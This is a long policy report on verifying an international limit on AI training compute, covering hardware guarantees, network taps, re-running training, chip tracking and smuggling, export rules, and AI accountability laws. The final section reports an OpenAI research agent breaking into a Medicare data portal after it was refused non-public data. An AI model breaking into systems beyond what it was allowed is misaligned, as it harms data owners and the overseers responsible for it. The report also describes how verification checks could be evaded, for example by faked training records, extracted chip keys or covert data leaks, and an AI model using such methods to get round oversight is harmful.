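Some of this technology is already in use. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. Programmers have also released a limited version of the certificates. However, inspectors would need certificates that cover everything a chip did, so that an operator couldn't hide an undeclared run by deleting its certificate. In 2025, Baker and colleagues could only outline how that might work.

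They doubt that current chips, or the next generation, are secure enough to resist a determined state. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies of this kind. Someone who extracts a chip's key can sign false reports that look genuine. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors would also have to trust a rival's device, such as a Huawei-designed chip.

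### A second processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would use a processor separate from the AI chip to do the checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure would protect both the chip and the guarantee processor. To help check compliance with the declaration rule, the guarantee processors in a data centre could together count the operations in a training run and sign the total, without disclosing anything else about the model.

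*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls for an open-source design, so that each side can look for hidden functions. The processor would also accept new rules, but only if parties named in advance approved them. This flexibility would help if governments later changed the threshold or decided to measure something other than FLOP.

To check past work, inspectors only need an enclosure that shows whether someone has opened it. If the processor also has to stop future forbidden work, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone attacks it. That would make the guarantee stronger but harder for governments to accept, because a fault or a hidden command could shut down their own data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

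Petrie and Aarne wanted the devices to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that if manufacturers built them into new chips, those chips would replace older ones in frontier development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after the work started. Adding the devices to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find them easier to disconnect. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated FlexHEG as requiring research and development, so widespread use in 2027 looks unlikely.

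### Taps on the network

A network tap records data passing through a cable. Taps between AI chips would show inspectors a lot about the work in progress, because the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly. But Baker and colleagues warn that capturing all of this traffic would require redesigned networking hardware, some of which manufacturers package with the chips. The taps would also be useless for encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the keys.

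Cankaya and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement, with taps only on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. Each tap computes a hash (a short string that changes if the data changes) of the data passing through it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator has to keep the original data. Later, the inspectors can pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator can't send more innocent-looking data instead, because its hash wouldn't match.

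Neither the operator nor the inspectors have to trust a processor the other supplied. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side gets its own copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

A tap at the boundary is meant to make it difficult to get the results of a hidden training run out, but it would not detect the run while it was happening. Cankaya and colleagues found that tiny variations in a model's ordinary answers could still carry hidden information. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte, enough for a large model, in less than three days. The best remedy would be to make the answers exactly reproducible, so that inspectors could detect any variation.

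Nobody had tested the design in hardware when Cankaya and colleagues published it in June 2026. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They argue that existing network equipment does similar work at the higher speed, and expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Re-running a sample of the work

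Inspectors can repeat part of a training run to check that the declared work produced the declared model, which even a complete record of the data centre's traffic and power use can't prove. Developers regularly save the model's parameters during training. The operator would submit hashes of these saved versions, the code and the data while the run was under way. Later, the inspectors would choose a segment of the run at random, start from the parameters saved at its beginning, and check whether the declared code and data produce the parameters saved at its end.

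Suppose the operator divides the site's 90 days into 10,000 segments, each covering 13 minutes of work by all the chips. In 5% of them, the chips did something other than what the record says. A random check has a 95% chance of missing these false segments, so the probability that 60 checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula and point out that the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total amount of work. The number rises as false segments get rarer. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of finding one.

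The 60 checks would cover 0.6% of the site's work. With 500 chips of the same speed and efficiency, inspectors could complete them in about 11 days.

The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose at random, that the operator can't change the records once it knows their choice, and that a false segment always fails the check. If one false segment in five passed, the probability of finding at least one would fall to 91%. False segments could pass, because researchers have found ways to make a training record look right without doing the work. Baker and colleagues say that countering this takes further tests. Honest segments can also fail. If 1% of them did, 60 checks at an honest site would have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

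Honest work can fail a check because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order may give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the type of chip and on what other work it is doing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they always took the model's most likely next token.

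The DiFR method allows for this noise when checking a model's answers. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the operator has to use random numbers that the inspectors can reproduce. The inspectors then run a trusted copy of the model and compare the tokens. In tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. When an operator secretly used a cheaper version of the model, with its parameters rounded to four bits, the differences were larger, and 300 tokens were enough to identify the cheaper version almost every time.

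Karvonen and colleagues tested only the running of models. Training may be harder to reproduce, because a small difference in one step can affect every later step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates methods for proving how a model was trained as needing research and development.

In principle, an operator could supply a cryptographic proof that it had done a computation correctly, so that the computation would not need to be re-run. Producing these proofs takes far too long for large models. One system described by Karvonen and colleagues needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters, so proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

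### A data centre that both sides trust

Inspectors can re-run a segment only if they have the model, code and data, which no company would willingly hand to a rival government. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a mutually verified data centre, where the two sides could run the checks without exposing the material.

Baker and colleagues explain how the sides could divide control of such a place. The inspecting side would supply and guard the chips, so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control what left the building and might let out only a "pass" or "fail" for each test. Its guards could search departing staff for storage devices, and a metal shield around the room could block radio signals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Scher and Thiergart's report, suggests in its *Summary* (2026) that an AI system could examine the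 work without leaking sensitive data. Both sides would first have to trust that system.

If the inspectors use a different type of chip from the operator's, someone has to convert the software, and the results may not match exactly. If they use the same type, they run the risk that the operator's supplier has built in hidden functions. The facility would also hold some of the world's most valuable secrets in one place, so a security failure there could do more harm than one at an ordinary site.

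Work on such a facility was at an early stage in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and is supposed to publish both failures and successes. The article comes from the companies themselves and gives no results.

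Researchers seem to be converging on similar designs. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, describes a workshop in Berkeley attended by about 40 people. Most agreed that operators should declare their work, that devices outside the chips should collect evidence, and that a separate cluster with tightly limited outgoing data should check it. Cankaya calls the field "tiny", and participants found almost nobody in mainland China working on treaty verification for AI. The joint paper by Shih and colleagues is a sign that some Chinese scholars are interested.

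### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues organise the methods into six "layers", and count FlexHEG as a kind of network tap.

| Layer | Evidence | Could it work with existing chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | Signed records of its work | Only if the chips are secure enough | Hardware flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Yes, but the strongest version needs new networking hardware | Complex to build and analyse |
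| Sensors | Power use and other physical signals, combined with re-running | Yes | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Yes | Those involved may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Yes | Those involved may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Yes, even without the other side's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

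The last three layers need little new technology. They rely on large AI projects being hard to keep secret because they involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to an early Gemini model. Secrecy will become easier if AI systems take over more of the research.

Baker and colleagues believe that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. If each had an even chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. But the chances are unlikely to be fully independent. A government that gave the prohibited work to a small, carefully vetted team would weaken all three personnel layers at once. Taps and sensors could also share a weakness if the same trusted cluster analysed the data from both.

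Harack and colleagues' scheme is narrower. It mainly uses simple verification devices in ordinary data centres to collect evidence, and the mutually verified data centre to analyse it. They forecast that such a scheme could work within a few years, even if developers train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve rapidly, and the treaty covers secret military work. The scheme gives engineers a clearer plan than six parallel layers would, but more of it depends on one facility that neither side has yet agreed to build.

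Shih and colleagues consider their three approaches complementary. Inspections and interviews seem to count as oversight, signed certificates and re-running as proof, and monitoring devices as infrastructure. Baker and colleagues' classification is more useful for finding which methods might fail together, because it groups them by what they depend on. The Safe AI Forum's three categories may be more useful to negotiators, who must decide whether to rely on people, mathematics or equipment.

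*How to Catch a GPU* compared eight earlier proposals, including reports by Baker et al., Harack et al. and Scher et al. Seven would use on-site inspectors, but only three would re-run declared work, which is the most direct way to test a declaration.

### Why a limit on compute weakens

As better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, governments would have to lower the threshold. A tenfold improvement would lower it to 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden run of that size would take up a much smaller part of the site's time, so the inspectors would need many more checks to find it.

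| Threshold | Share of the site's 90 days needed for a hidden run | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 32% | 8 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.2% | 92 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.32% | About 930 |

These figures assume that the whole run happens at this site, at 40% of top speed, and that every false segment fails when inspectors re-run it. The operator could use shorter segments so that re-running them takes less computing. Sensors are harder to adapt, since a power measurement with an error of 5% can't reveal a run that uses 0.3% of the site's capacity. Baker and colleagues therefore expect devices outside the chip to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

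*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about declared sites. It argues that the controls there still work at a lower threshold because they cover each chip individually, though enforcement becomes more expensive as more organisations become able to break the rule. This argument is convincing if the monitoring of each chip is accurate, or if governments are willing to switch off the chips they can't verify.

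A lower threshold would still miss what developers gain by running a model for longer, as Daley noted. By the formula given earlier, training a model with 300 billion parameters on five trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model works through 100,000 tokens before answering, it uses about a hundred times as much compute and may do much better on a hard problem. The developer could also run many copies and keep the best answer. The operator's record would be accurate and every sample would match, but the model might still do things that once required a training run above the threshold.

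Governments could extend the rule to running models, but companies also run models to serve their customers, and a copied model can run anywhere with enough chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a model's parameters so that they can't leave the data centre, and monitoring that site closely. The boundary taps would help keep the parameters inside. Monitoring the site would require inspectors to judge what people were using the model for, which would expose much more private information than counting operations.

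Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should instead cover whichever models are most advanced at the time, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before many others acquire them. If these preparations took too long, governments could slow the growth of computing by limiting chip production, or perhaps restrict the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both would be costly, and the second would require inspectors to examine the research that companies most want to keep secret.

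## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

Accurate declarations give little assurance unless inspectors can also find what a party left out, as the IAEA learned from Iraq's undeclared enrichment programme. Inspectors could account for every chip-hour at the 10,000-chip site in the earlier example and find nothing wrong, while the operator used an identical secret site to complete three runs at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold every 90 days. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden chips will probably be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous training runs need less compute.

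### Following chips from the factory

A monitor could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips scrapped − chips found at declared sites

The number of chips made is the easiest part to establish. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so memory sales could be used to check the count. Sales records would then show who bought the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would collect several years of these records from manufacturers and distributors. It notes that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records, so companies wouldn't have to reveal their full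 customer lists.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a more thorough search would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is only 5% of the total, but enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips. An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch has located the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

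### Timing a chip's reply

A registry could list each chip's serial number, owner and location, but the owner might move the chip afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald describe three ways to check where a chip is. Inspectors can visit, which works well but costs so much that they would reserve it for risky exports. An auditor can direct a live video tour, which is cheaper, but the owner could stage it or fake it with AI. A computer can also measure how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

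For the timing check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the message has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster than signals in optical fibre, at up to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would use a limit of 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

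This is a maximum distance because cables take detours, and routers and the chip itself add delays. Even a chip in the next street might take 10 milliseconds to respond. The 1,000 km circle includes Singapore, southern Thailand and much of Sumatra. Servers in other cities would add more circles, and the chip has to be where they all overlap, but that area could still be hundreds of kilometres across. The check can show an inspector that a chip is outside China, but not its address.

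The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but to make it seem closer they would have to cheat in some other way, such as by extracting the chip's secret key and giving it to a computer near the server. That computer would then answer for a chip in another country. The method also can't track chips that are switched off in a crate or warehouse. If a chip stops answering, it may be broken, in storage or in a secret data centre, so someone has to go and look.

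### How large a hidden cluster must be

Suppose each hidden chip, like those in the earlier examples, has a usable speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and draws 1.4 kW. A cluster of 100,000 would then perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 140 MW |
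| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 29 days | 14 MW |
| 5,000 | 19 months | 58 days | 7 MW |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 9.5 months | 1.4 MW |

These figures roughly describe Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers still use as a unit of compute. Nvidia's newer B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, judging by the conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A cluster of 5,000 B200s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months. If each drew 2 kW, the cluster would need 10 MW.

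With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s isn't very useful. Its owner would have to keep it secret for 19 months, and better algorithms elsewhere might make the model obsolete before it was finished. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the owner could break the rule in two months.

### Satellites and electricity records

Analysts can find the largest of these clusters in satellite images without the host country's permission. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes what they look for at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. The main hall is usually a very large building with a flat, pale roof. A substation, rows of backup generators and often cooling towers with large fans stand around it. Repeated images also show the progress of construction, and for sites in Tennessee and the United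 Arab Emirates they revealed discrepancies with the companies' announcements.

Satellite images can't show the chips inside a building, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that the images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Infrared images can help show whether a site is in use, because a building full of busy computers may stay at about the same temperature all day.

Small sites are much harder to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Cooling explains much of the difference. A 10 MW data centre may occupy only 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers, which is unusual for such a small building. A 1 MW data centre can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with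 ordinary air conditioning.

The cluster of 5,000 H100s, at 7 MW, is therefore below the size at which the classifier worked. Four missed sites are weak evidence for an exact cut-off, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But a state hiding a cluster can also build it underground or disguise it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

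Electricity records can also help reveal undeclared data centres, because a busy data centre draws nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use less at night. The draft treaty describes these records as less sensitive than other intelligence and easier to share. They can't identify a data centre by themselves, since cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW raises the estimate to between 10,000 and 30,000. A site with its own gas turbines might not appear in a utility's records, and a cheating government could falsify the records before sharing them.

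### Customs records and people who talk

When chips cross a border legally, both countries should record the shipment, so a mismatch can expose smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could errors in classifying the goods or recording their origin. Bank records can show who paid for a shipment and reveal the owner behind a shell company. Neither trade nor bank records help much with chips that a state makes and pays for at home.

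Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit agents, so they may learn things that images and invoices would not reveal. They rarely want to show other governments their evidence, because that could expose a source. But a state with the right to request inspections could ask for one at a particular address without explaining why it suspected that site.

A whistleblower may know both where a hidden site is and what it is for. Baker and colleagues note that the chance of one coming forward depends partly on how many people know the secret. Suppose each employee independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year. A project with 500 employees then has a 39% chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 has a 5% chance.

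People are less likely to report their own government than to report a smuggler. The US Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Nobody can collect such a fine from a foreign government, so it couldn't fund a reward for exposing one. Engineers on a government's secret project may also believe in it, and those who don't could face prison for revealing it. They would probably need a safe way to contact inspectors and a country willing to take in their families. Inspectors would have to check their reports, since a rival government could plant a false one.

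### Smuggling as a test of chip tracking

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there is some evidence about how well people can track chips when buyers try to hide them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the central estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute.

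Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips in court cases and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

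The estimates are broadly consistent but not independent, because Epoch's count of sellers relies heavily on the earlier work. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and called the stock figures "patchy and likely unreliable". Epoch also had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public. It used a median of 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80% plausible. The high end of Epoch's estimate would be enough to fill thirteen hidden clusters of 100,000 H100s each.

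The allegations are much larger than what anyone has proved. Epoch noted in April 2026 that most of them had yet to be tested in court.

| Case | Allegation | Status in the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, an American server maker | Employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, and at least $510 million worth reached China | Prosecutors filed charges in March 2026 |
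| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites | Press investigation; nobody has shown that the missing chips went to China |
| Three people arrested in March 2026 | They ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million and falsely certified that these were not for China | Arrests |
| Hao Global | It sent 1,776 H100s to China | Plea deal |

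The figures for the third case come from BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, and the others come from Epoch's report. Supply-chain accounting worked as it should in the Megaspeed case, where someone compared import records with an inventory and found a gap of about 50,000 chips. But the inventory couldn't show where the missing chips were. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A seller loses revenue if its customers turn out to be smugglers, so a monitor shouldn't rely on the seller to look for smugglers.

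The evidence also arrives late. The $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the charges became public. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

A treaty might work better than export controls. China doesn't forbid the sale of smuggled chips, so American investigators can expect little help there, but a treaty could require the Chinese government to open its records. This would work less well if the government itself cheated by helping the smugglers. Enforcement also depends on funding. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, as short of funds and reliant on outdated technology.

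### The new rules on rented and exported chips

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them abroad. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data for building AI models, and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025), and the trip may not have broken any rule. Many companies thought such rentals were legal. But BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited them since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

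The Commerce Department made the restriction explicit in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. On the assumptions used above, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is far below what a frontier training run requires.

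The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting its work among several sites. It can also apply to chips already abroad. A data centre needs permission if it starts renting them to a restricted customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier must assume the use is prohibited, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and sends monthly reports.

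These duties will create records of who uses advanced chips outside the United States, which an international registry could later build on. But they depend on suppliers and data centres checking their customers, and a front company with convincing papers may pass those checks. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Those two figures can be checked against each other. If a data centre reported 10,000 H100s but drew 50 MW, more than three times what those chips should need, its operator would have to explain the difference.

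Congress was also close to requiring location checks. In March 2026 a House committee voted 42–0 for the Chip Security Act, though that version did not require companies to install tracking technology, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

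Nvidia and other companies had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its location software at sites outside the United States. Rivalry with China seems to have sped up development of this verification tool, though governments' resistance to limits might suggest the opposite. But the tool tracks chips in other countries, so the United States didn't have to accept any limit on itself.

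### Why delay is costly

Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate and 5% of it remains untraceable, a million missing H100-equivalents will become 2.5 million in a year and more than six million in two. A registry that starts at the factory can stop this number from growing, but it can't find chips that have already disappeared, so each year of delay leaves more chips to search for. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for those sold before the agreement.

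Old chips break down and fall behind new ones, so a secret stockpile loses some of its value. But better algorithms let the same stockpile train more capable models each year.

### Many small sites, and chips made in China

A state could also divide a forbidden training run among several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days if they worked together without losing any speed, and each would draw only 7 MW. In practice, slow connections between the sites would make the training somewhat less efficient, though MIRI considers further advances in distributed training likely.

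More sites give inspectors more chances to find one. If each of the twenty sites independently had a 10% chance of being found, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* suggests that inspecting one site could turn up evidence leading to the others, even if the operator had disguised the traffic between them. MIRI thinks this and other methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems optimistic if the sites are ordinary commercial buildings and a government is helping to hide them.

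Chips made in China would be missing from foreign companies' sales records, but for now there are relatively few of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Most of the computing power that China could hide in the next few years will therefore have passed through foreign companies.

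If Nvidia produced the equivalent of ten million H100s in a year, even 1% of that would be enough for the largest cluster in the table. To account for Chinese chips, inspectors would need access to the factories that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* considers secret factories for frontier chips infeasible at present because of their size and complexity, so inspectors would know which factories to visit. But American export controls encourage China to make more of its own chips, and as it does, foreign sales records will cover less of its supply.

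China would have even more reason to worry about hidden American chips. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. If 5% of each country's stock were untraceable, the missing American chips would have about seven times the computing power of the missing Chinese ones. The Chinese government could look for American data centres in satellite images, building permits and the press, as Epoch's researchers do. But Epoch acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are too obscure to find this way, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. Chinese inspectors would need the sales records of American companies to get a reliable count, just as American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

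## Holding AI companies to account

A government can give foreign inspectors reliable sales records or accident reports only if its own companies have to keep them. Several jurisdictions now impose such duties on AI developers, mainly to protect their own residents. These duties amount to accountability, as Bovens defines it, only if someone outside the company can question its conduct and impose consequences.

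### Who checks, and who chooses the checker

A published safety policy sets out what a developer promises to do about severe risks, such as which test results would delay a release. Incident reports describe what has gone wrong. An outside auditor compares the developer's conduct with its policy or with a legal standard. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine models long before release. Whistleblower protection makes it safer for employees to report what the company has not disclosed. Liability lets people who are harmed sue for compensation.

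| Part of the system | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | Who reads the result | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Nobody; anyone can read it | What the company publishes | The public | A fine, if the law makes the policy binding |
| Incident report | The law names a government office | What the company reports | That office, usually in confidence | A fine for a late or missing report |
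| Outside audit | Usually the company | Whatever the law or contract covers | The board, sometimes a regulator | Often only a damaged reputation |
| Embedded evaluator | The company | Unreleased models, training records and staff | The company and, after redactions, the public | A damaged reputation |
| Whistleblower's report | The employee, from a list of protected recipients | What the employee knows | A regulator or a senior manager | An investigation |
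| Lawsuit | The court system | Documents and witnesses that the court can compel | The parties and usually the public | Compensation or a court order |

An AI company usually chooses the people who see most of its work, but the officials who can fine it rely largely on its own reports. A court can both demand evidence and impose a penalty, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

### What the laws require

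California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million the year before. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a safety policy, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The policy must describe their approach to outside assessment, but the law doesn't require them to hire an assessor.

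Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law trusts companies to design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and relies on government bodies to verify what the companies claim. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify these claims, so enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. ARI is right about the text, which has officials review what developers send them but doesn't provide for routine inspections. Ziosi is more favourable to the law, but also thinks California needs to get better at assessing models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

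New York's RAISE Act uses California's thresholds but gives developers less time to report an incident. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, which SB 53 does not allow California to do.

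| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for the strictest duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
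| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, while the largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53 would be $1 million. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records for past misbehaviour by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The fine is therefore unlikely to make a company of that size comply with SB 53, though the risk of bad publicity might.

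Two other states' laws fill some of the gaps. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, while Connecticut has concentrated on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks. The Illinois audits will be the first routine outside check of this kind that an American state has imposed on frontier developers.

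California has started with AI auditors. Under SB 813, signed in September 2026, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organisations accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. No developer has to undergo an evaluation, although a California State Senate press release credits the law with establishing independent evaluations of AI. A developer might still want an audit because, if someone sues, a court may treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in 2025 to create a public register of AI auditors, through which people could also report misconduct by auditors.

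### The Medicare breach

An accident in Australia shows how much a reporting deadline can achieve. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from e-mails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

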